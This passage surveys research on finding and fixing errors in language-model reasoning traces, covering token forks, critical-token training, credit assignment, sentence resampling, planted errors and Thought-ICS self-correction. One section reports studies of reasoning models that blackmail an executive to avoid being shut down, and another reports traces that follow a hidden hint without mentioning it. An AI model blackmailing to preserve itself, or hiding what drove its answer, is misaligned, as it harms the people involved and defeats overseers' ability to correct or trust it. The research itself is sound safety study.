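
Suppose that in step 2 of the pen trace, the model gives 74 a probability of 0.6 and 72 a probability of 0.4. If 5% of continuations from 74 and 95% of those from 72 reach $69.80, then before the model chooses between them, its chance of reaching that answer is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 41%. After it writes 74, the chance falls to 5%.

On one factual question that Bigelow and colleagues tested, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until the 34th token. Nearly all the probability then moved to the wrong answer, Mia Sara. The team used a statistical test for sudden changes to distinguish such shifts from gradual drift. They used a second test to examine alternatives the model might have written but did not, because the outcomes along the original path don't show the effects of these alternatives.

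Across seven tasks, the team found many forking tokens. Some were expected, such as a choice between 2021 and 2024 when the question is who the British head of state is. Others were punctuation marks, spaces or the choice between "that" and "who". A punctuation mark can change the outcome without being a mistake, so forks are places to explore and not necessarily errors. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a fork may matter less in a trace where the model later revises its conclusions.

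### Probing with paraphrased questions

Shi and colleagues developed a way to choose a token without rollouts from every position or known answers. The model first solves the original question and writes several paraphrases of it. It then reads its own solution after each paraphrase and predicts every token again. A position becomes a candidate if the model's preferred token there differs from the one in the solution. The team scores each candidate by the gap

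Δ = P(preferred token) − P(token in the solution)

and keeps the position with the largest gap. If a paraphrase of the pen problem made the model prefer 72 with probability 0.7 and left 74 with 0.2, the gap would be 0.5.

At that position, the model tries its ten most likely tokens, including the original, and completes the solution for the original question and each paraphrase. The method selects the answer to the original question that the paraphrases agree with most often. This gives the following accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, where GSM-Hard contains harder arithmetic problems:

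| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one solution | 77.4 | 28.0 | 31.0 |
| majority vote among 48 solutions | 80.6 | 31.8 | 37.8 |
| majority vote over paraphrased questions | 83.6 | 33.2 | 40.6 |
| full method at a random token | 82.1 | 40.3 | 42.1 |
| chosen token, ordinary majority vote | 87.2 | 47.4 | 48.2 |
| full method | 88.2 | 49.7 | 50.0 |

The random-token control separates the benefit of finding the right position from the benefit of branching and voting. Branching at a random token gave 43% of the full method's gain over a single solution on GSM8K, and almost 60% on GSM-Hard and MATH500. Choosing the position added another 6 to 9 points.

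The control covers only one small model. For Mistral 7B, the full method scored 14.6 on MATH500, barely above the 14.2 that an ordinary majority vote scored. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 56.7% on the 2025 AIME but only from 30.0% to 33.3% on another competition. The method took about six to eight times as long as a single solution on GSM8K.

Paraphrases can also change the problem. In one example from Shi and colleagues, a robe takes two bolts of blue fiber and half as much white. Two of the five paraphrases change the amount of white to one and a half times as much as the blue, and a third changes it to slightly less than double. If the answer changes after such a paraphrase, the new answer may be correct for the changed problem.

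### Tracing wrong tokens to memorized patterns

A model may write a wrong token because that token often followed similar words in its training text. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* tests this with a method called STIM, using OLMo 2, whose training corpus is searchable. At each position, STIM takes the model's 20 most likely tokens and calculates three rank correlations between how likely each token is and how often it appears in similar contexts in the corpus. The local score is based on how often a token follows the words just before it, and the other two on how often it occurs with influential words from the question or from earlier in the answer.

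In one trace, the model had to count how often "pitanga" appeared in a list and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score for the 5 was 0.81, because "appearing 5" is common in the corpus, while the other scores were 0.24 and 0.03. On GSM8K, the local score was the highest of the three for 67% of the wrong tokens. When the researchers rewrote the problems with unusual numbers, such as long or binary ones, the share fell to 47%.

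To test whether the scores could locate errors, the researchers took steps that a process reward model had flagged and asked GPT-4o to name the wrong tokens. On the arithmetic word problems, the highest-scoring token was wrong 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a random token. Averaged over all four tasks, the figures were 31.2% and 14.2%.

The scores are less useful for deciding whether a step is wrong. On ordinary problems, correct steps had higher scores than wrong ones, probably because familiar patterns often give the right result. The evidence is also correlational, since the researchers did not remove a pattern from the training data and check whether the error disappeared. Other researchers look for causes inside the network, such as attention heads that promote wrong tokens.

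### Training on selected tokens

In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for critical tokens in correct solutions. They replaced each token with the model's second most likely token and then its third, and let the model finish the solution each time. A token counts as critical if both replacements lead to a wrong answer. In a correct pen trace, 72 would be critical if 74 and 76 both led to a wrong total. A word such as "so" would not be critical if "thus" led to the same total.

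Only 7% to 12% of the tokens were critical. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned five models on GSM8K solutions using only these tokens, and compared the results with training on all tokens. They also trained on an equal number of high-entropy tokens. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability: it is 1 bit if 72 and 74 are equally likely, but about 0.08 bits if they have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The table gives average accuracy on eleven mathematics benchmarks:

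| Model | All tokens | High-entropy tokens | Critical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3 | 50.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8 | 55.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1 | 60.7 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.7 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 39.7 | 39.3 | 42.3 |

Training on critical tokens gave the best results for every model, although the gain for Llama was only half a point. Critical tokens did not have consistently higher entropy than other tokens, which suggests that selecting by entropy would often pick different positions. For example, a model can give the 72 a probability close to 1 even when its answer depends on that token. More than 80% of the critical tokens for Qwen2.5-7B were numbers. Training that model only on numbers worked better than training on all tokens but worse than training on critical tokens, while for Llama, training only on numbers lowered scores substantially.

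The idea of selecting high-entropy tokens comes from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which uses only this minority of tokens in reinforcement learning and attributes effective learning to them. Ruan and colleagues' comparison does not show whether that claim is right, because they used entropy to choose tokens for supervised training on correct solutions. High-entropy tokens, where the model is undecided, may be more useful in reinforcement learning, which has to explore different solutions.

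### Credit for tokens, segments and whole traces

Reinforcement learning usually gives a reward for the final answer, and the training method must decide how much credit or blame each part of the trace receives. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, compare three choices. If V is the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point, the credit for a unit is

A = V after the unit − V before it

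Suppose V is 0.70 at the start of the pen trace, 0.75 after step 1, 0.05 after step 2, 0.03 after steps 3 and 4, and 0 at the end. Step 2 then receives a credit of −0.70, and step 4 receives zero. The common method GRPO instead compares each trace's reward with the average reward of several traces on the same problem and gives every token in the trace the same credit. If most of the other traces succeeded, the correct statement about shipping would receive the same negative credit as the 74.

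PPO, an older method, trains a second model called a critic to estimate V at every token. A perfect critic could assign the whole drop to the 74. But the critic is typically as large as the model being trained, and Guo and colleagues cite evidence that its estimates are often unreliable.

Segment Policy Optimization (SPO) divides the trace into segments and estimates V at the boundaries by sampling continuations. For short traces, it ends a segment after a fixed number of low-probability tokens, because V is more likely to change at those tokens. On GSM8K, SPO's accuracy was 6 to 12 percentage points higher than that of PPO and GRPO. On MATH500, where traces were longer, it was 7 to 11 points higher than GRPO's when the model was limited to 2,000 or 4,000 tokens.

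This supports intermediate units for training, but SPO differs from PPO both in using larger units and in replacing the critic with sampling, so better estimates may explain part of its lead. SPO can also combine segment-level and token-level credit by applying a segment's credit only to its low-probability tokens. If the model had written the incorrect 74 with high confidence, however, this rule would skip it. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) continues work on credit for individual tokens.

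### Where the token is too small a unit

Replacing a token that only inherited an error, such as the 7.40 in the pen trace, leaves the source of the error in place. If the model left out a step, there may be no wrong token to replace. Lin and colleagues had 25 such solutions, and in 21 of them the critical token differed from the one the annotators marked.

Most alternatives also make no difference to the result. In Ruan and colleagues' correct solutions, about nine in ten tokens had at least one replacement that still led to the right answer. Changing "The discount is" to "This discount comes to", for example, only rewords the same idea. A search over every token therefore uses most of its computation on choices that do not affect the result.

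That computation grows roughly with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has more places to cut and more text to regenerate after each cut. With 64 continuations per token, each about as long as the text it replaces, a trace of T tokens needs about 32T² new tokens. A trace of 4,418 tokens, the average in DeltaBench, would need about 625 million. Cutting only at the boundaries of its 16 sections would take about 2.3 million.

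Even with 64 continuations per position, measured success rates are noisy. If the true success rate is 50% at two neighboring tokens, the difference between their measured rates has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Over thousands of positions, some large drops will occur by chance. Confirming small changes takes many more samples, which adds further computation to the search. Some methods that sound token-based avoid such a search, including Token-ICS, which quotes passages rather than single tokens.

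## Deleting, editing and resampling sentences

Unlike a single token, a sentence is usually long enough to state a plan, a result or a doubt. Researchers can delete a sentence, replace it or have the model generate a new one, then check whether the rest of the trace changes. These experiments measure how much a sentence influences what follows, but they don't show whether the sentence is wrong.

### Three measures of influence

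In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that steer the rest of a trace. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, on ten MATH problems that it solved in 25% to 75% of attempts. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, averaging 144 sentences each. GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function. The most common functions were computation (33%), recalling facts (20%), planning (16%) and "uncertainty management" (14%), which covers doubts, re-evaluation and backtracking.

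Earlier studies often measured a sentence's influence by stopping the trace after it and making the model answer immediately. Computation mattered most by this measure, but the measure leaves out any effect a plan had on which computation came next.

The team's first measure therefore lets the model finish its reasoning, applying to sentences the kind of rollouts that Bigelow and colleagues ran at tokens. The model writes 100 continuations from just before a sentence S and 100 from just after it. In the first group, each continuation opens with a new sentence T. An embedding model, which converts sentences to lists of numbers so that their meanings can be compared, scores how similar T is to S. The team keeps only continuations where the similarity is below 0.8, the median. The counterfactual importance of S is then

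importance(S) = KL[p(answer | T replaces S, T differs in meaning) ‖ p(answer | S)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

The sum runs over all answers a, and the result is zero if the distributions are identical. Suppose a version of the pen trace states that the discount applies only to the goods. With that sentence, 90% of continuations reach $69.80 and 10% reach $69.30, the result of discounting the shipping too. If a different sentence replaces it, the continuations split evenly between the two answers. The sentence's importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

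A sentence that wrongly extended the discount to shipping and left only 10% of continuations correct would also score 0.51. Bogdan and colleagues describe the measure as the extent to which a sentence makes the answer incorrect, but the formula does not distinguish sentences that make a correct answer more likely from those that make it less likely.

Planning and uncertainty management had higher counterfactual importance than computation or recalled facts. The same pattern appeared in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems. However, the similarity filter may exaggerate the difference. If the model first wrote "36 × 2 = 74" and a new continuation began with "36 × 2 = 72", their embeddings would probably be similar, and the filter would discard the corrected version. Resampled computations did tend to be similar to the originals. The estimate also becomes noisy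 when fewer than about ten continuations pass the filter.

The second measure uses the network's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the text so far. The team averaged these weights for each pair of sentences and calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four positions later. Some heads, which the team calls receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The 16 most concentrated heads tended to concentrate on the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Sentences that involved planning, uncertainty management or self-checking received the most attention from these heads, and computation sentences received very little.

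The team tested whether receiver heads matter for reasoning by switching off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads and running it on 32 problems. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 27.7% when they switched off receiver heads and to 37.3% when they switched off other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads switched off, the figures were 48.8% and 52.7%, too close to show that the choice of heads mattered. A sentence's attention score depends on its position, since later sentences share attention with more earlier text.

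The third measure blocks all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and records how much the model's token predictions change in each later sentence. It is meant to capture only direct effects, whereas resampling also captures effects that pass through the sentences in between. Blocking attention puts the network in a state it never encounters in ordinary use, so the team checked the results against resampling. The correlation was positive in 19 of 20 traces and averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Attention from receiver heads had a similar correlation with resampling, at 0.22. The three measures therefore give similar results for broad categories, but they will often differ on which individual sentence matters most.

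### A trace in which re-checking exposed a mistake

Bogdan and colleagues applied all three measures to a trace in which a model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model planned to multiply the number of base-16 digits by four and calculated 5 × 4 = 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the initial zero does not count.

The trace then continued as follows:

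| Sentence | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 11 | the number has 20 binary digits |
| 12 | it should check this by actually converting the number |
| 13 | it could calculate the decimal value and find the number of digits from that |
| 32 | the decimal value is 419,430 |
| 41 | that value needs 19 binary digits |
| 44 | there is a discrepancy |
| 46–63 | repeats both calculations and gets 19 again |
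| 66 | perhaps leading zeros do not count |

Resampling showed that the chance of a right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, which had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Of the five resampled sentences that the team lists for that point, two proposed converting the whole number and led to the right answer. The other three, including one that proposed converting only the first few digits, led to wrong answers. Making the model answer right after sentence 13 would not have revealed the sentence's importance, because the calculation it started was not yet complete.

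Blocking attention to sentence 12, where the model decided to re-check, strongly affected sentence 43, where it compared the new result with the old one, and sentence 66, where it explained the difference. Sentence 66 comes more than 50 sentences after the decision. The team chose this single trace as an illustration, so it does not show how often a re-check finds a mistake. After sentence 66, the trace still expressed uncertainty and returned to the question of which of the two answers was right.

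### When the model writes a deleted sentence again

Deleting a sentence may not change the answer because the model can write the sentence again. If someone removes "The discount is 7.40" from the pen trace, the model will probably calculate the discount a little later, because the problem requires it. An unchanged answer then doesn't show that the model could do without the sentence.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure this tendency as resilience. They resample from the sentence and search the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample from the matching sentence and search again. The resilience score is the number of rounds in which the content returns before it disappears. They then calculate a stricter version of counterfactual importance using only continuations where the content never returns:

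importance⁺⁺(S) = KL[p(answer | no later sentence matches S) ‖ p(answer | S)]

They tested the method on a scenario from earlier safety research, in which a model handling a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about the model's own survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", usually disappeared after one to four rounds. These sentences had almost no effect on the outcome, with an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003, while planning sentences had more influence.

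The ordinary measure had given all sentence types similar scores in this scenario, so accounting for repetition changed the conclusion. But the stricter measure also has a weakness, because continuations that never mention an idea may differ from the others in further ways that could affect the answer. In the pen problem, for example, continuations that never mention the discount might come mostly from attempts that misread the question.

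### Off-policy edits and on-policy resampling

Macar and colleagues also compared off-policy and on-policy ways of changing a sentence. They inserted thoughts such as doubts, ethical considerations and alternative options into traces heading towards blackmail or whistleblowing. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from other models or from the same model's other traces. For the on-policy version, they had the model write many possible next sentences and selected those with the intended meaning.

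Off-policy sentences had small and inconsistent effects on the final decision. On-policy sentences had larger effects in a more consistent direction, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. Inserting sentences at random positions produced a similar pattern. One likely reason for the small off-policy effects is that an inserted sentence often does not fit the surrounding reasoning, so the model ignores or soon overrides it.

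The immediate reactions show a smaller difference. The team classified the text just after each insertion by whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it or changed its plan:

| Task and source of the sentence | Ignored | Acknowledged | Changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail, resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing, handwritten | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
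| Whistleblowing, resampled | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics, handwritten | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
| Mathematics, resampled | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |

In mathematics, the models ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Resampled sentences still scored slightly higher on a separate five-point scale of local effect, at 3.84 compared with 3.49. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. A note that 36 × 2 is 72 is equally valid whoever writes it, while an ethical doubt may have little effect in a trace where the model is already planning blackmail. The case for resampling over editing is therefore weaker for mathematical errors than for decisions.

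On-policy resampling is also limited to sentences that the model sometimes writes by itself. If the model never writes 72 at that point in the pen trace, the correction has to come from another source.

### Disturbances planted in reasoning models' traces

Von Recum and colleagues tested off-policy edits on a much larger scale, using nine reasoning models and 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems. They made edits 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way through each trace. The models usually recovered, and early edits did more harm than late ones.

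The models usually needed extra text to recover. The next table shows how much trace length changed after each kind of edit, excluding the inserted text. The medians come from the study's separate figures for nine models.

| Edit | Median change in length | Mean change in length |
|---|---|---|
| another model adds a sound step | +6% | +50% |
| another model paraphrases the trace so far | −37% | +28% |
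| random characters make the last step unreadable | +18% | +86% |
| a Wikipedia paragraph replaces the last step | +158% | +229% |
| another model adds a wrong step | +16% | +58% |
| another model adds a false mathematical fact | +20% | +64% |
| the start of an unrelated train of thought replaces the last step | +35% | +96% |

The means are much higher than the medians mainly because of one model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. Its traces grew by about 390% after a wrong step, but also by about 400% after a sound one, so most of that growth was probably not a response to the error. Without this model, the mean increase after a wrong step falls from 58% to 16%. Irrelevant text lengthened traces much more than a mistake in the reasoning did, perhaps because a wrong step is still about the right problem.

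The models expressed doubt more often after most edits. A classifier judged 15.3% of sentences in undisturbed traces to be expressing doubt, and the share returned to normal within about five sentences of an edit. Paraphrasing instead lowered the share, to 6.8% in the paraphrased text and 7.6% in the text the model wrote afterwards. This fits the explanation that accuracy fell because the paraphrases removed cues for self-correction. Lost content may also explain part of the fall, since GPT-5.1 judged only 93% of a sample of mathematical paraphrases equivalent to the originals.

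The team also planted up to five wrong steps in the same trace, letting the model write a paragraph between one and the next. The results on logic problems depended heavily on the model:

| Model | 1 wrong step | 3 wrong steps | 5 wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 48.4% | 45.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 89.4% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 94.3% | 93.4% |
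| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

The additional errors reduced accuracy less than the first result would suggest. If the 7-billion-parameter model had an independent 94.2% chance of recovering from each wrong step, it would answer only 74% of problems correctly after five wrong steps.

In another test, one model continued a disturbed trace that a different model had begun. QwQ-32B reached the right answer in at least five of eight attempts on 97.1% of problems when it continued traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the small model continued QwQ-32B's traces, it did so on only 67.1% of problems, barely more than the 65.3% with its own traces. The model that continued the trace mattered far more than the one that began it. The switch came only 30% of the way through, so most of the reasoning was still to come.

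These recovery rates probably overstate how often models recover from their own mistakes, because another model wrote the wrong steps. A model may easily reject a mistake it would not normally make, but accept one that comes from its own misunderstanding.

### Early and late errors

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCoT*, report the opposite effect of timing, with later errors doing more damage. They planted errors in correct GSM8K solutions and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct continue from there. They either changed one number slightly (a numeric error) or replaced an operator with its inverse, such as multiplication with division (a symbolic error).

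| Steps in the solution | Step with the error | Type of error | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | numeric | 95.8% | 81.1% |
| 4 | 3 | numeric | 95.8% | 66.2% |
| 4 | 4 | numeric | 95.8% | 44.1% |
| 3 | 2 | symbolic | 96.2% | 78.3% |
| 3 | 3 | symbolic | 96.2% | 39.4% |
| 2 | 2 | symbolic | 98.9% | 54.9% |

Zhang and colleagues call this late-stage fragility. They contrast it with the idea that early errors do the most harm because they spread, but say their results refine that idea rather than refute it. The table covers no errors in the first step, so it cannot show how the earliest errors compare with later ones.

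The largest drops occur in the last step, where the solution normally states its answer. An error there often changes the answer, and the model has little text left to notice it. In the pen trace, the model could still notice that 74 is wrong while working out the discount or the total. If its only mistake were in step 5, it would have to re-check that step after apparently finishing. However, this explanation is incomplete, because an error in step 3 of 4 also caused about twice as large a drop as one in step 2.

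The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| | von Recum and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | nine reasoning models | one ordinary instruction-following model |
| Text | long traces with doubts and re-checks | solutions of two to four steps |
| Latest error | with about 10% of the original trace left | in the final step |
| Edit | seven kinds, most of them added to or replacing the last step before the cut | a changed number or operator within a step |
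| Problems | only ones that all the models had solved | GSM8K problems with correct initial solutions |

The type of model and the length of the text probably matter most. A reasoning model has often found and checked its answer by 90% of the way through a long trace, so a late disturbance conflicts with a lot of correct text. Near the start, the trace contains less that could reveal the mistake. In a four-step solution by a model that rarely re-checks its work, an early error at least leaves several steps in which the model might notice it. Neither study tested the other's type of model, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

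Zhang and colleagues also built a correction method on their finding. It scores the risk of each step k in a solution of K steps as

risk = w × e^(αk/K) × (1 − quality)

Here w and α are constants fitted to the planted-error results, and quality combines checks of the step's logic, arithmetic and clarity. With α above zero, a late step needs a higher quality score than an early one to avoid correction. The team corrected the risky steps and fine-tuned models on the corrected solutions. When the team did not shorten the solutions, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 86.2% to 86.9% on GSM8K and from 48.6% to 48.8% on MATH-500. These small gains are little reason to check late steps more strictly, and the results do not separate the effect of the position weight from that of the method's other parts.

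### Influential sentences and wrong sentences

A sentence can have a large influence without being wrong. In the base-16 trace, the most influential sentence was the sound proposal to convert the number to decimal. The mistake was the earlier plan to count every base-16 digit as four binary digits. Resampling from just before the most influential sentence would discard the sentence that led to the correction and leave the mistake in the text.

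Another trace from Bogdan and colleagues shows that a re-check can strongly influence the answer even when it targets a step that was already correct. The problem asks how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. The model counted 48 pages with a 4 in the units place, although there are 49, and so got 89 instead of 90 when it subtracted its totals. The sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" then made later checks 25 to 32 percentage points more likely. One of those checks revisited the hundreds place, where the model's count was correct, and made the closing answer 41 percentage points more likely.

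A wrong sentence can also have no effect on the answer. In ProcessBench, experts found wrong steps in about half of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers, and reasoning models recovered from most of the wrong steps that von Recum and colleagues inserted. Fixing such a step helps if the aim is a sound argument or clean training data, but it will not improve the answer.

Counterfactual importance may also miss the errors a model makes most consistently. If a model nearly always applies the pen discount to shipping, most alternative sentences will lead to the same $69.30, and the sentence that states the mistake will score close to zero. Bogdan and colleagues avoided this by choosing problems the model sometimes solved. They did not formally study error correction.

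Sometimes many sentences together lead to a wrong answer. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they selected a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by longer and longer openings of that trace, and let it continue. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often in traces written with the hint. Replacing any one sentence would probably leave most of this bias in place.

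Influence is still useful for deciding where to resample, because continuations from a point with a high influence score tend to reach different answers. Choosing the correct continuation requires a verifier or a known answer.

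## Finding the first wrong step and resampling from there

An influential sentence is not necessarily wrong, so a more direct approach is to find the first wrong step, keep the steps before it and have the model generate the rest again.

### The 2023 findings on self-correction

Using the BIG-Bench Mistake dataset, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues found that the models of 2023 located errors poorly but could correct an error once given its true location. In the same year, Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models struggled to judge their own reasoning without outside feedback such as test results or known answers, and that revising it often lowered their accuracy.

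Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) discuss both findings in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. They consider it unsurprising that a model can correct an error at a known location, because continuing from a correct prefix takes the same abilities as solving the problem from the start. They ask whether models can locate the error themselves.

### Generating and backtracking one thought at a time

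Thought-ICS (Iterative Correction Sampling of Thoughts) needs only prompts and a program that manages them. The program prompts the model to write its next reasoning step (one observation, calculation or deduction) and then a closing marker. It adds this "thought" to the text and prompts for the next one, until the model gives an answer or has written 100 thoughts. The model therefore marks where each thought ends as it writes, although the program also ends a thought at a blank line.

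A verifier then accepts or rejects the answer. After a rejection, the program numbers the thoughts and prompts the same model to identify the one containing the first critical error. If the model picks thought 2 of the pen trace, the program keeps only thought 1 and regenerates the rest. The cycle repeats until the verifier accepts an answer, the model finds no error, or the program reaches its attempt limit.

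In one example, a third of a group of unstable particles survive the trip to a detector at a Lorentz factor of 20 (a measure of how close their speed is to that of light), and the task is to find the factor at which two thirds would survive. The model set up an inequality backwards in step 6 and concluded in step 10 that the factor was about 40. It first identified step 10 as the error, so the faulty step 6 stayed in the prefix and the second attempt gave the same wrong answer. It then identified step 6, went back to step 5 and reached the right answer, about 54. The first choice confused where the error showed with where it began, and PRO is designed to distinguish the two.

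A model can also restart from a useful place without understanding its mistake. In another of the paper's examples, the ordinary solution used −59 instead of −55 as the value of 4x − 23 at x = −8. Thought-ICS initially made the same error. The model then identified its method as the mistake, although the method was sound, and solved the problem with a different one. In a third example, it marked a correct equation in step 1 as wrong, restarted from the beginning and used the same equation in its successful attempt.

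### Results when an oracle checks the answer

Samanta and colleagues tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six benchmarks. Three covered competition mathematics, and the others covered arithmetic word problems, common-sense questions (CSQA) and graduate-level science (GPQA). They used 100 problems from each benchmark, or 40 for the smallest. An oracle compared each final answer with the known one and reported only whether it was wrong.

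In the comparison method, Token-ICS, the model writes an ordinary continuous trace. After a wrong answer, the model quotes the passage where the error likely occurs, and the program cuts the trace there.

Samanta and colleagues report that Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points over ordinary traces. The table shows averages over the five benchmarks with full oracle results, and separates the effect of writing thought by thought from the effect of correction.

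| Model | Ordinary trace | Ordinary trace, then Token-ICS | Thought by thought, uncorrected | Thought-ICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.2 | 27.6 | 22.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.1 | 42.2 | 41.7 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 34.2 | 25.8 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.4 | 56.0 | 47.9 | 67.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 44.0 | 48.1 | 64.2 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.0 | 67.8 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.2 | 65.5 | 56.9 | 72.1 |
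| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.5 | 60.1 | 67.8 | 81.7 |
| Average | 40.6 | 50.2 | 48.5 | 67.3 |

Thought-ICS gained 27 points on average, about 8 from writing thought by thought and the other 19 from correction. Correction added 10 points on average for Token-ICS. For Qwen2.5-32B, correction helped Token-ICS more (22 points) than Thought-ICS (16 points), though Token-ICS's ordinary traces also had more errors to fix.

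Writing thought by thought may help partly because it allows more tokens. Ordinary solutions were limited to 2,048 tokens, whereas Thought-ICS allowed up to 100 thoughts of 150 to 500 tokens each. On AIME problems, GPT-OSS-20B went from 21% to 61% before any correction. If the limit cut off long ordinary solutions, that would explain the jump at least as well as better-organized reasoning would.

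The experiment also lacks the most informative control, which would restart from scratch after each wrong answer, with the same oracle and the same number of attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 65% of the time without any localization. The paper includes a majority vote among ten ordinary solutions, which averaged 48.3%, but the vote had no oracle to determine when to stop.

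This matters most for multiple-choice questions. Someone who guesses at random among GPQA's four options, and is told after each guess whether it was wrong, will find the answer within ten guesses 94% of the time. With Thought-ICS, Llama 3.2 3B rose from 22% to 63% on GPQA, but only from 5% to 12% on AIME, where guessing rarely works. Samanta and colleagues leave open whether the method corrects errors or succeeds through well-organized resampling.

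### How well the models located their errors

Samanta and colleagues judged the locations by having Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini each name the first wrong thought. All three agreed in 51% of cases and were within one step of each other in 74%. When the models disagreed, the team used the earliest answer as the reference step. A prefix counted as clean if the tested model cut at or before that step.

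By this standard, Thought-ICS produced clean prefixes in 60% to 80% of cases, depending on the model, and Token-ICS in 30% to 45%. The reference models mostly placed errors in the first half of a trace, so cutting at a random thought would probably give a clean prefix less than half the time. Thought-ICS did better than that, but Token-ICS may not have. The larger models' choices clustered around the reference step, so cutting too early does not explain their scores. A model that always named the first thought would score 100%, but it would be starting over each time.

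The two sets of percentages were measured differently. Thought-ICS positions are step numbers. For Token-ICS, the team had to match quotations to the text, with a tolerance of 10% of the solution's length, and only a third of the cases had usable positions from both the tested model and the reference models. The main Thought-ICS analysis also covers only 5,133 of 18,655 localizations, because smaller models often ignored the required answer format. Including nearly all the localizations lowered the overall rate of clean prefixes only from 65.1% to 62.6%.

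Resampling from a clean prefix succeeded two to four times as often as resampling from one that still contained an error. The overall gap in success rates was about 5 percentage points, so most single attempts failed even from a clean prefix. Removing the error may not explain the whole difference, since a model may find errors more easily in problems it is also more likely to solve. Token-ICS had a similar gap of 4.4 points, which suggests that a clean prefix is about as useful in continuous text.

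The two methods differ at once in how they prompt the model, how much space they give it and how they ask it to locate the error. Giving a number is easier than reproducing a passage exactly, and Token-ICS started over whenever it could not match the quotation. A fairer test would split ordinary traces into numbered sentences after they are generated and ask the model for a number. Samanta and colleagues argue that boundaries added afterwards do not reliably follow the reasoning, but they did not test this alternative.

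The first version of *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* said that models reliably localize errors in the structured format and fail to do so in ordinary traces. The ICML 2026 version says only that models can localize errors "more reliably" with the structure, which fits the evidence better.

### When the model must check its own answer

Without an oracle, the same model must check whether its answer needs correcting. With a single checking call, it flagged 68.3% of wrong answers and accepted 66.9% of right ones. Correction then made 10.9% of the right answers wrong and 6.2% of the wrong answers right. At those rates, correction lowers accuracy whenever more than about 36% of the initial answers are right. If half are right, accuracy drops by about 2.4 percentage points.

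Running nine checks per answer did not solve the problem. Requiring all nine to reject an answer reduced the broken answers to 6.0%, but it also reduced the fixed ones to 3.5%. When one rejection was enough, 21.4% were broken and 8.1% were fixed.

The way the cycle ended was more informative:

| Why the cycle ended | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| the model accepted its answer | 2.5% | 6.4% |
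| the model rejected its answer but found no wrong thought | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| the program reached its limit on attempts | 77.4% | 5.4% |

A correct answer is hard to recover once the model has rejected it, because there may be no error to find and each new attempt can introduce one. Samanta and colleagues therefore made the program keep a corrected answer only if the model accepts it. Otherwise, the program returns to the initial answer.

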